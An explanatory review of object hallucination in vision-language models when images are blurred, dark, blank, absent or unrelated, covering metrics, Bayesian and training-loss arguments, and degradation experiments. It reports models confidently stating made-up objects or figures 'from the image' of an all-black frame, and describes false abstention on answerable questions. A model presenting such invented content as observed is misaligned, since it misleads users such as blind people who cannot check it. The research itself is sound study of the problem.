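# Object hallucination in image captioning and vision-language models when the image is blurry, dark or empty

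## How image models produce descriptions, and the ways an image can be unclear

Object hallucination means naming or describing an object that is not in the image. It occurs in captioning models, which describe a picture without being asked a specific question, and in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) replaced a photograph with an entirely black image and asked Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision whether the image supported the statement "the man is inside washing dishes". The model answered that it did, and its explanation described "a person standing in front of a sink, actively engaged in washing dishes". Even the original photograph would not have supported that answer, since the dataset lists it as contradicting the statement. The man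 and the dishes came from the wording of the request, and the model presumably added the sink because sinks and dishes usually appear together.

Anyone who can see the picture can spot this kind of error immediately, but a blind person who photographs a label to ask what is on it cannot, and neither can a program that receives only the model's text.

### From pixels to words

Most current vision-language models have three parts. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) presents a clear example, a system that keeps the three separate. The image encoder is a neural network that turns each small patch of the picture into a vector, a list of numbers. The projector, a much smaller network, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, a text generator trained on a very large amount of writing, takes in the converted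 patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer.

The parts can differ greatly in size. In Lee and colleagues' system, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the projector 50 million and the language model, GLM-5.2, 743 billion. Those proportions are extreme, but the layout is common. The widely used Qwen3-VL models share it, with a projector that combines each two-by-two block of visual features into a single unit, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same layout in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors sit in the language model's context alongside the text. Llama 3.2 Vision instead keeps the image out of the word sequence, and the language model accesses the image features through separate connections, known as cross-attention. Pitta and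 colleagues' black frame shows that this design does not prevent hallucination.

The language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. If $Z$ stands for the converted patches, $q$ for the question and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is

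$$p(a \mid Z, q) = \prod_t p(a_t \mid Z, q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

Each word the model writes depends on the image features and on the text so far, including the model's own earlier words. The language prior is the set of probabilities the model would assign to the next word from the text alone, and it can be strong. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about images, without showing it the images. It answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 56.8% when it had the images and 12.2% expected from random guessing.

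An invented answer can build on itself because each step makes the next more likely. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an all-black image and asked, "What was the increase in population between 1999 and 2013?" The model first explained that one must subtract the earlier figure from the later one. Then it wrote "From the image:" and listed 45 million for 1999 and 60 million for 2013. After "From the image:" the natural continuation is a figure, and after 45 million, in a reply about an increase, it is a larger figure.

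Nothing in the model's design stops this process when the image is blank. An encoder returns patch vectors for a black frame just as it does for a sharp photograph. The model generates a sentence such as "the image is completely black" in the same way as any other, and only if it selects those tokens over the alternatives. Sometimes it does. For example, a modified version of the same Qwen model was given a black image and asked what someone had added to a sign. It replied that the image was completely black, with no visible text.

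Older captioning models worked on the same principle with simpler parts. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared systems in which an image-recognition network extracted features and an LSTM, an earlier kind of sequence network, wrote the caption word by word. One design gave the LSTM the features only at the start of the sentence, another gave them at every word, and the better ones let the LSTM focus on particular regions of the picture. These models were trained on captioned photographs, could not take questions and produced a single sentence. Present-day models have far more general knowledge, and so far more material for plausible guesses.

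### Degraded, blank, absent and unrelated images

Studies of "bad" images cover at least four different inputs, and a sensible reply to one can be wrong for another.

| Input | What it is | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded image | A real picture that has lost detail through blur, darkness, noise, low resolution or obstruction | Answer from what remains visible and state what the picture no longer shows |
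| Blank image | An image file with no content, such as an all-black or all-white frame | Report that the image is blank |
| Absent image | A request that refers to an image when none came with it | Report that no image arrived and ask for it |
| Unrelated image | A clear picture that does not show what the question asks about | Say that it does not show this, or describe what it does show |

Researchers often pool these kinds of input. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) treats blank frames and pure noise as a single condition, and Ahmed and colleagues combine blank images with two kinds of unrelated image in their headline figure. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for confident descriptions of images that nobody had supplied, and Ahmed and colleagues also use it for blank and unrelated images. In this wider sense, which is more useful here, a mirage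 is a confident answer that treats an absent, blank or unrelated image as if it showed the subject of the question. A mirage rate is the share of such inputs that produce a mirage, according to a stated judge. Two published rates may be based on quite different mixtures of input.

These categories also overlap in practice. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to photographs in eight steps, reducing visibility from 250 metres to 1.95 metres. All eight steps produce degraded images, but in the thickest fog a distant object is effectively invisible, so for a question about that object the image is effectively blank. Whether a swapped-in image counts as unrelated also depends on the question. "Which image is brighter" can be answered from any pair of images, and Ahmed and colleagues left 154 generic questions like this one out of the main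 results of one of their tests because a swapped-in image might answer them.

Unrelated images vary widely in how closely they resemble the image the question calls for. A chest X-ray of the wrong patient looks just like the right sort of evidence. A scanned travel expense report looks nothing like a film poster, but when Ahmed and colleagues attached one to a question about which "phase 2" movie features various planets, the model still answered *Guardians of the Galaxy*. That may well be the right film, but the answer came from general knowledge, and the reader can't tell that the picture contributed nothing.

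When no image is attached, the language model has only the text to go on. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) gave several models multiple-choice questions about "the image" without attaching one. Asked what was visible, GPT-5 in its thinking mode answered "a person's arm", and a version of Qwen-Max answered with a red and white striped wall, which was not among the options. The instructions hardly invited an objection because they asked for a single phrase, although "no image" would have met that requirement.

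Degraded images need the most judgment, because they usually still show something, and the right reply depends on whether the question needs the missing detail. Take a dim photograph of a kitchen in which the outline of a table is clear but the things on it are not. If the question is which room this is, "I can't answer" leaves out information that the image provides. The caption "A table with plates and glasses" includes objects that can't be identified in the image. The useful reply says that the picture shows a kitchen with a table, and that it is too dark to tell what is on the table. If the question is how many glasses there are, the same photograph doesn't support any answer.

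Abstention means declining to answer, or reporting that the image does not support an answer. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) uses a rule similar to the one above. Its models must abstain when critical evidence is occluded, too small, blurred, cropped out or absent, and otherwise give the best short answer from what is visible. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) uses a second model to check whether a refusal correctly names the missing visual evidence, so a bare "I don't know" does not pass. Most tests are cruder. They offer an "unanswerable" option beside the ordinary ones but do not allow a partial answer with its limits stated, which is often the best reply for a blurred photograph.

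A model can also err by declining to answer when the image is valid and supports an answer, which is called false abstention. A model that refuses everything never invents an object but is useless, so an abstention rate on bad images means little without the false abstention rate on good ones.

### Counting invented objects

The two classic measures of object hallucination come from work on clear pictures, and both are older than the current models.

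Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018. It compares the objects that a caption names with the objects in the picture, and it has two forms:

- CHAIRi is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned.
- CHAIRs is the number of sentences with a hallucinated object divided by the number of all sentences.

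"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives the example of a photograph of a woman on the phone, which one model captioned "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The caption names a person, a cell phone and a bench, but there is no bench in the photograph. CHAIRi is therefore 1/3, or 0.33, and CHAIRs for this single sentence is 1. Another model mentioned only a woman talking on a cell phone, and its caption scored 0 on both. Yet CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human ones, gave the caption with the bench a higher score, 0.87 against 0.54. Such mismatches were a large part of the case for a new measure.

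To calculate the ratio, Rohrbach and colleagues counted only the 80 object types that annotators had labelled in MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They mapped synonyms to those types ("player" to "person") and made sure that a hot dog did not count as a dog. Their list of the objects in each picture combined the labels with the objects mentioned in human-written captions, because either source alone missed some objects and inflated the hallucination count. On the main test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model.

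Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR was unstable for models that can follow instructions. LLaVA, an early vision-language model, had a CHAIRi of 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". The second prompt produced longer replies, which leave more room for error.

Their alternative, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), replaces the caption with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions concern objects that are present and half concern objects that are not. For a photograph of a table, a chair and a cup, six questions might cover those three objects and three absent ones, such as a fork, a knife and a bottle. A model that answers yes every time gets three of the six right, an accuracy of 50%. Its precision (the share of its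 yeses that are correct) is also 50%, and its recall (the share of present objects that it confirms) is 100%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the five models in the study, produced exactly these figures on two of POPE's three versions.

The versions differ in how they choose the absent objects: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. The third version is the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, scored an F1 of about 89 on the random version and 78 on the third.

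On clear pictures, neither measure tests whether a model would notice an unusable one. Every picture is legible and every POPE question has an answer, so a model that cannot recognise a black frame could still get a perfect score. Applying the same measures to spoiled pictures does not fix this. If the photograph of the woman is darkened until nothing is visible but keeps its original labels, the guess "a woman talking on a cell phone" still has a CHAIRi of 0. The honest caption, "the image is too dark to make anything out", names no objects, so its CHAIRi is zero divided by zero. Both captions have a CHAIRs of 0. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that the image shows to be wrong from objects that nobody can verify from the image. CHAIR detects the first kind, but the second is the main concern when a picture is dark or blurred.

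POPE allows only yes or no answers, but if fog hides half the scene, neither can be justified in reply to "is there a car in the image?" Fauzan and Surya found this problem in a 200-image pilot and changed their design. They draw a red box around the relevant part of the image, ask what the object inside it is, and in one version of the prompt add the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide".

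Both measures remain in use as checks on ordinary hallucination. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) runs CHAIR on detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, so its scores are not comparable with those from 2018, which were for one-sentence captions. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated POPE's MSCOCO images and found errors in the labels. Correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models. *Mask What Matters* (2026) uses the corrected labels. *ESC* (2026) runs POPE alongside HallusionBench, a set of 1,129 yes-or-no questions, some of them about edited images. For free text, newer work marks the exact words that are wrong. *HalluWord* (2026) does this, as does the annotation scheme in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which has separate labels for invented things, misread text and wrong counts.

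Researchers now use other tests for unusable images. Asadi and colleagues' Phantom-0 consists of visual questions in 20 categories with the images removed. Ahmed and colleagues show each question with its proper image, a blank one and two unrelated ones. MM-UPD, one of the benchmarks in *Dr. No* (2026), pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. Its dual accuracy measure gives credit only when the model answers the solvable version and abstains on the unsolvable one, so a model that always answers or always declines scores zero.

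*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) instead separates the two errors, using questions about the spatial layout of scenes where something blocks the view. It measures precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Some models abstained often but frequently did so on answerable questions, while others were more precise but very rarely abstained. No model scored above 55% on both precision and recall.

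## Mathematical arguments for why a model guesses when the image tells it little

Bayes' rule gives the simplest reason for a model to name an object that a blurred photograph does not show. The rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move the probability of a claim. Let $K$ be the claim that there is a keyboard on the desk, and let $v$ be the image. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(K \mid v)}{P(\text{not } K \mid v)} = \frac{P(v \mid K)}{P(v \mid \text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)}.$$

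The last fraction, the prior odds, is how likely a keyboard was before anyone looked at this picture. The fraction before it, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely this picture is if the desk has a keyboard than if it doesn't.

Suppose that 70% of scenes like this one include a keyboard, so the prior odds are 7 to 3. A clear photograph of a bare desk might be 50 times as likely without a keyboard as with one. The odds become 7 to 150, and the probability of a keyboard drops to about 4%. If the photograph is so blurred that the front of the desk is a grey smear, a keyboard could be hidden there, so the picture is perhaps only 1.2 times as likely without one. The odds are then 7 to 3.6, a probability of about 66%. An all-black frame is equally likely with or without a keyboard, so the probability stays at 70%.

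The 66% estimate is reasonable, since a person who knew how common keyboards are and saw only the smear should reach it too. But the uncertainty is lost when the model turns the probability into words. Suppose the caption so far is "A desk with a monitor and a", and the model gives 66% to "keyboard" and spreads the other 34% over "lamp", "mug" and so on. A system that always picks the likeliest next word writes "keyboard", and the finished caption is the same as it would have been at 99%. Across a hundred such photographs, it names a keyboard every time and is wrong about 34 times. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities doesn't help. Each caption still names an object without expressing doubt, and on a yes-or-no question about whether a keyboard is present, this method is right only 55% of the time, against 66% for always answering yes.

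The calculation covers two possibilities about the desk. Bayes' rule doesn't assign a probability to "The picture is too blurred to tell", because that statement is about the picture. Whether a model says it depends on how people trained and scored the model.

### How closely models follow the rule

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and a total above zero favours a keyboard. In the keyboard example, the prior contributes +0.85, the clear image −3.91 and the blurred image only −0.18. The total is about −3.1 with the clear image and +0.7 with the blurred one.

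Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether real models add evidence in this way. They gave four open models an image and a passage of text that disagreed, for example a photograph of a blue sky and a passage that described it as grey. They blurred the image by steps and replaced a growing share of the passage with random words. Their formula is

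$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0,$$

where $s$ is the model's log-odds for the text's answer over the image's answer, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, each measured separately, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it has neither. An ideal observer would have both weights, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$, equal to 1. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one spoiled source, then predicted the answers for new examples across combinations of the two. The formula accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth, Gemma 3. A rule that simply follows the more confident source did much worse, and so did the formula with both weights fixed at 1. The models blend their sources roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, but each has its own bias towards one source or the other.

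Blurring the image moved answers towards the text. On scanned documents, the mildest blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, while on photographs the shift was gradual. The likelihood ratio thus depends on how much detail the question requires as well as on the amount of blur. For example, a photograph too blurred to show a keyboard may still show that the room is an office.

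A passage in the prompt is not the same thing as a background expectation about desks, and Barua and colleagues did not vary such expectations independently. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, come closer to the keyboard case. They used pictures that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder where a model expects a parrot, and fitted

$$\text{log-odds that the image wins} = a \log \tau - b\,\pi + c.$$

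Here $\pi$ is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image, and $c$ is a constant. The clarity $\tau$ is $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ for a blur of $\sigma$ pixels. Both $a$ and $b$ were reliably positive in ten of eleven open models, so a blurrier picture and a stronger expectation each pushed the answer towards the expected object. For LLaVA-1.5, $a$ is 0.31, so a blur of 8 pixels cuts the odds that the model sides with the image to about 27% of their value without blur. LLaVA-1.5 sided with the clean image 73% of the time, so the formula predicts that it sides with the blurred one about 43% of the time. Clarity also had a positive weight in three commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

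The effect is consistent, but clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the variation in whether the model followed the image or its prior. The Bayesian account therefore predicts the average direction of blur's effect, but does poorly at predicting individual cases, such as whether a model will report a keyboard on a particular blurred desk. Both studies also compared the scores of two candidate answers, neither of which was "I can't tell".

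### What the training loss rewards

Training could in principle teach a model to make that third reply. Ahmed and colleagues offer two propositions about why ordinary training does not.

Let $V$ be an image, $Q$ a question about it and $A$ the correct answer, all drawn from a training distribution $D$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{v,\,q,\,a} D(v, q, a)\, \log p_\theta(a \mid v, q),$$

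where $D(v, q, a)$ is the share of training examples with that image, question and answer. It is the average over $D$ of a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. Two more quantities measure uncertainty. $H(A \mid Q)$, a conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is what remains for someone who also has the image. The difference between them,

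$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V),$$

is the conditional mutual information, the information that the image adds to the question.

Proposition 1 compares the best possible model, $\theta^*$, with $\theta_{\text{text}}$, the best of the models whose answers stay the same whatever image they receive. The gap in loss between them is exactly the information in the image:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

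Under this kind of loss, a model does best only when it gives each answer a probability equal to the answer's true frequency given the input the model uses. The lowest expected loss is therefore $H(A \mid Q, V)$ for a model that uses both inputs and $H(A \mid Q)$ for a model that uses only the question. Subtracting one from the other gives the result.

A model gains less from using the image when the training answers are easier to predict without it. Suppose every training question asks whether there is a keyboard, and every photograph is clear enough to settle it. If 70% of the answers are yes, the best model that ignores the photographs has an average cross-entropy loss 0.61 nats higher than a perfect model's. The difference falls to 0.20 nats if 95% of the answers are yes, and to 0.06 if 99% are.

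For 46% of the questions about the ten kinds of image that Ahmed and colleagues collected, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points, depending on the domain. These figures count correct answers and do not measure $I(A; V \mid Q)$, but the range suggests that the argument is strong in some domains and weak in others.

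Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the training loss "cannot identify grounding", meaning that it cannot separate a model that uses the image from one that ignores it. This is true only within a tolerance, because whenever the image adds any information, a model that uses it has the lowest loss, and sufficiently thorough training should favour that model. The proposition shows that the incentive to use the image can be weak, but Ahmed and colleagues say in an appendix that it does not show that training produces a model that ignores the image. They suspect that training tends towards such a model because the language model is already heavily trained on text at the start, which leaves the visual side little to improve. The proposition does not depend on this hypothesis.

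The same reasoning applies to blurred pictures. If the training set contains blurred photos of desks, labelled by people who knew what was on them, the model with the lowest loss answers "keyboard" with probability 66%. It guesses even though it has learned to use the image perfectly well. It assigns "I can't tell" only as much probability as that answer has in the training data for such pictures.

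Proposition 2 concerns images that the training set lacks altogether. The loss is an average over $D$, and Ahmed and colleagues assume that every image in $D$ is present and matches its question. The model's response to a blank or unrelated image never enters the average, so two models can have identical losses and behave in completely different ways on a black frame. The model must still produce some set of probabilities there. Ahmed and colleagues then add an assumption, introduced with the word "suppose": that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images it would expect with such a question. With $\varnothing$ for the missing image and $\hat p(v \mid q)$ for how strongly the model expects image $v$ with question $q$, this gives

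$$p_\theta(a \mid \varnothing, q) = \sum_v \hat p(v \mid q)\, p_\theta(a \mid v, q).$$

Ahmed and colleagues approximate this average by its largest term, the model's answer for $v^*$, where $v^*$ is the most likely image for the question. The model would then answer as if it had been given that image. Because people tend to photograph and publish what is noteworthy, the most likely image may be dramatic. Ahmed and colleagues connect this with the alarming diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues found in descriptions of medical images that were not provided.

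The first half of the proposition follows from the definition of the loss, but the second half is a guess about how the model behaves, which the mathematics doesn't require. A model might skip any stand-in for the image and answer from the wording of the question, and the loss would not penalise that either. The choice of approximation also changes the answer. In the keyboard example, averaging over the expected desks gives a 70% chance of a keyboard, while using only the likeliest desk, which has a keyboard on it, gives something near 100%. The two results agree only when one sort of image dominates the expectations, so the formula gives a near-certain answer in some cases and a hesitant one in others.

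The premise is also an idealisation, because some public datasets do contain unanswerable visual questions. One is VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people. Where such examples are rare or missing, the proposition does not rule out that further training could make the problem worse. When Ahmed and colleagues trained a model further on valid images alone, its mirage rate rose.

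### Inputs far from the training data

If the loss does not determine what happens on a black frame, the structure of the network may. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and then gave them inputs less and less like the training data, including rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. The predictions drifted towards a constant, and the constant was usually close to

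$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(f, y_i),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss. This is the best single prediction for someone who may not look at the input. For an ordinary classifier it is the frequency of each label in the training set. A classifier trained on desks, 70% of them with keyboards, would drift towards "70% keyboard" as its pictures dissolved into noise, which is also what Bayes' rule gives for a black frame.

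Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Features of an unfamiliar input line up poorly with the directions that the trained weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The remaining signal comes from the biases, fixed numbers that each layer adds regardless of the input, and their combined effect was close to the best constant. They proved part of this for a simplified class of networks. They also found exceptions, including adversarial images, which are altered to fool the network, and could not fully explain when the drift occurs.

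The networks in these experiments were small classifiers. A vision-language model given a black frame still receives an ordinary question, so only the image is unusual. If the image's contribution faded in the same way, the model would fall back on its language prior, the best answer to the question alone. This extension is plausible, but Kang and colleagues did not test it. The drift toward a constant also doesn't necessarily make a model confident. With ten equally common labels, the constant is 10% for each, so the classifier becomes less certain as the input degrades. It would look confident only where one answer was already common.

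*Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a different kind of failure in some networks, which divide their inputs into regions and apply a simple linear formula in each. Beyond the training data, these networks keep applying the outermost formula indefinitely, so their outputs can grow steadily more extreme and more wrong with no loss of fluency. Networks with bounded outputs settle towards a constant instead. Testing on familiar data may not reveal what a given network will do. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows that when the data are noisy enough, no test inside the training range separates candidate models that differ outside it. Two of its example curves are the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor approximation. They differ by less than 0.01 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12.

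There is more direct evidence of a fallback answer in language models. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions. Among the training questions on subjects the model did not know, half had B as the correct answer and half had C. On new questions, the model increasingly split its answers between B and C as the subject became less familiar. They call this the "blind guess", the response that does best on unfamiliar training examples for a model that can't tell them apart. In a second experiment, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the replies no longer depended on how unfamiliar the question was. Training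 data can therefore set the fallback answer, at least for text.

### When guessing scores better than abstaining

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess when unsure mostly because of how developers grade them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever $p > 0$. Of the ten popular tests they surveyed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

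Now let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty turns $t$ into the level of confidence at which answering starts to pay. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 there, but its own formula gives 3, as does the version that appeared in *Nature* the next year.) The keyboard pictures then score as follows, with abstaining always worth 0.

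| Picture | Likelier answer | Probability | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, bare desk | No keyboard | 96% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Blurred desk | Keyboard | 66% | 0.66 | 0.32 | −0.36 |
| Black frame | Keyboard | 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer "keyboard" for the blurred image and even for the black one. At $t = 0.75$, it should decline to answer for those two but still answer for the clear image of the desk.

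Kang, Wallace and colleagues had already run something close to a direct test on text. They trained models with a reward of 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options averages −1.75, so guessing was better than abstaining in the first version and worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the first kind of model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found similar behaviour in image classifiers in their 2023 paper. They trained a network to predict the reward for each choice, with 1 point for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On noisy pictures, its predictions drifted towards an average of −3.5 for every label, so abstaining had the highest predicted reward and the network abstained more often. A standard classifier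 on the same task almost never abstained.

These experiments put the score directly into training. Kalai and colleagues make a looser claim, that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their accuracy on public tests and so select for guessing. In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that such tests favour guessing. They had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The questions contained no images, but tests of vision-language models that score in the same way, such as POPE, create the same incentive.

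The scoring rule's threshold applies to the chance of being right, whatever that chance is based on, and this limitation matters more for images than for trivia. Suppose 90% of such desks have keyboards. A model given a black frame is then 90% sure, so it clears the 75% threshold and earns 0.6 points on average by saying there is a keyboard. This reply scores best, but it is a mirage because the picture contributed nothing. The table shows a milder case, in which the model is more confident about the black frame than about the blurred desk. A penalty for errors discourages guesses that are likely to be wrong. To discourage likely guesses that treat a blank image as evidence, the scoring must also check what the image supports.

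### Probable words and confident sentences

The arguments so far don't explain why the model states its guess without hedging. A model that prefers likely words would write "a desk with a monitor and possibly a keyboard" if that were more likely than the same caption without "possibly". The unhedged wording may well be more likely in captions, because their writers could usually see what they were describing. If one training caption in fifty hedged, and no more often for unclear pictures than for clear ones, the unhedged wording would be more likely at 66% just as it is at 96%. But this depends on the training text, and neither the Bayesian calculation nor the two propositions determine it.

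Grading partly explains why models guess in a confident tone. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than the safer "sometime in autumn", and a test that requires a date gives no credit for a season. Human preferences may explain more. After the first stage of training, developers often tune a model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which replies people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who supply those preferences often favour confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and that the reward model learns the same preference. It adds that later tuning often concentrates the language model's probabilities on fewer answers, which makes the model appear more certain.

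Training after the first stage can therefore change the probabilities themselves, so a model that starts out giving the keyboard a probability of 66% may later give it a different one. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities matched how often it was right, but they matched less well afterwards.

Training examples can also teach a model to add detail it has no basis for. Kang, Wallace and colleagues give an illustration in which a model fine-tuned on replies full of facts it did not know writes detailed replies containing errors, while one fine-tuned on replies without those facts writes shorter, more accurate ones. The same could happen with images if the caption writers saw the training photographs at full size but the encoder received them shrunk. The model would then learn to mention small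 objects it could not detect.

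## Experiments that blur, darken or obscure the image by degrees

To test how missing detail affects a model's answers, researchers start with a clear photograph and a question whose answer they know. They damage the photograph in steps and ask the same question at each step. If the answer changes, the damage is the likely cause, since the rest of the input stayed the same.

The numbers of correct answers, invented objects, and statements that the image is unclear all matter, but many studies report only the number of correct answers. If accuracy on a hundred photographs drops from 90% to 60%, the thirty lost answers might be invented objects, overlooked objects, or statements that the photograph is too dark to tell. An ordinary benchmark marks all of these as wrong.

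### What each kind of damage removes

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This wipes out lettering, edges and texture but keeps broad areas of colour and light. According to research reviewed in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), vision models tend to rely on texture, which makes them particularly sensitive to blur. Motion blur averages along a line, so it smears detail in one direction only.

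Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, darkened images with gamma correction, which raises each pixel's brightness (from 0 for black to 1 for white) to a power. This brings dark tones closer together. With a power of 3, their strongest setting, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.125, and a dark grey of 0.2 becomes 0.008, about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is almost black. They also added noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount, because real cameras produce it in dim light. Large shapes stay visible because the shifts average out across them, but faint contrasts and small objects don't.

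Lowering the resolution discards pixels, and an object disappears once it covers only one or two of the remaining pixels. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, reduced images to as little as 1/32 of their original width and height, which leaves about a thousandth of the pixels. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that models were highly sensitive to damage that changes an image's geometry or resamples its pixels. Unlike all of these, obstruction removes everything in one region and leaves the rest intact.

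The stated dose can be misleading, because most systems resize a picture before the encoder receives it. If a system shrinks a photograph from 3,360 pixels wide to 336, a blur of 8 pixels shrinks to 0.8 of a pixel and hardly matters. A study that blurs large photographs and finds a model robust may therefore have tested it on nearly undamaged pictures. Vankadaru and DuTell found this effect of resizing in three models with small fixed inputs. When they damaged the full-size picture, clarity had almost no weight in whether the model's answer followed the image (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01 in their formula). The weights rose to between 0.31 and 0.33 when they applied the same doses after resizing. In the seven analyses that set the dose at a fixed input size, the strongest blur reduced the share of cases in which the answer followed the image by 20 to 48 percentage points.

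The effect also depends on which part of the image is damaged. In the same experiments, blurring only the object that the question was about shifted models away from the answer the image supported, but greying out an equally large area elsewhere hardly shifted them. Light blur over a medicine label can therefore do more harm than heavy blur over the table beneath it.

### Falling accuracy

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three models on 42,078 questions from twelve benchmarks, blurring the images in seven steps until object outlines were indistinguishable. On RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE's yes-or-no questions about objects, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Always giving the same answer would score roughly 50%. Across all the benchmarks, the models scored about the same with the strongest blur as they would have with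 no image.

| Model | Clear picture | Strongest blur | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

The larger Qwen model did slightly worse with a blurred image than with no image. No model consistently declined to answer when the blur was at its worst. Averaged over the benchmarks, between 29% and 48% of answers, depending on the model, stayed the same at every step.

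Zhou and colleagues emphasize that these unchanged answers were right 93.3% of the time on RePOPE, and take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on the lost detail. The figure is not very surprising, because an unchanged answer is the same one the model gave to the clear picture. Its accuracy is therefore the model's clear-picture accuracy on those questions, and clear-picture accuracy was 92.7% overall. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that some unchanged answers are justified because the evidence was still visible after blurring.

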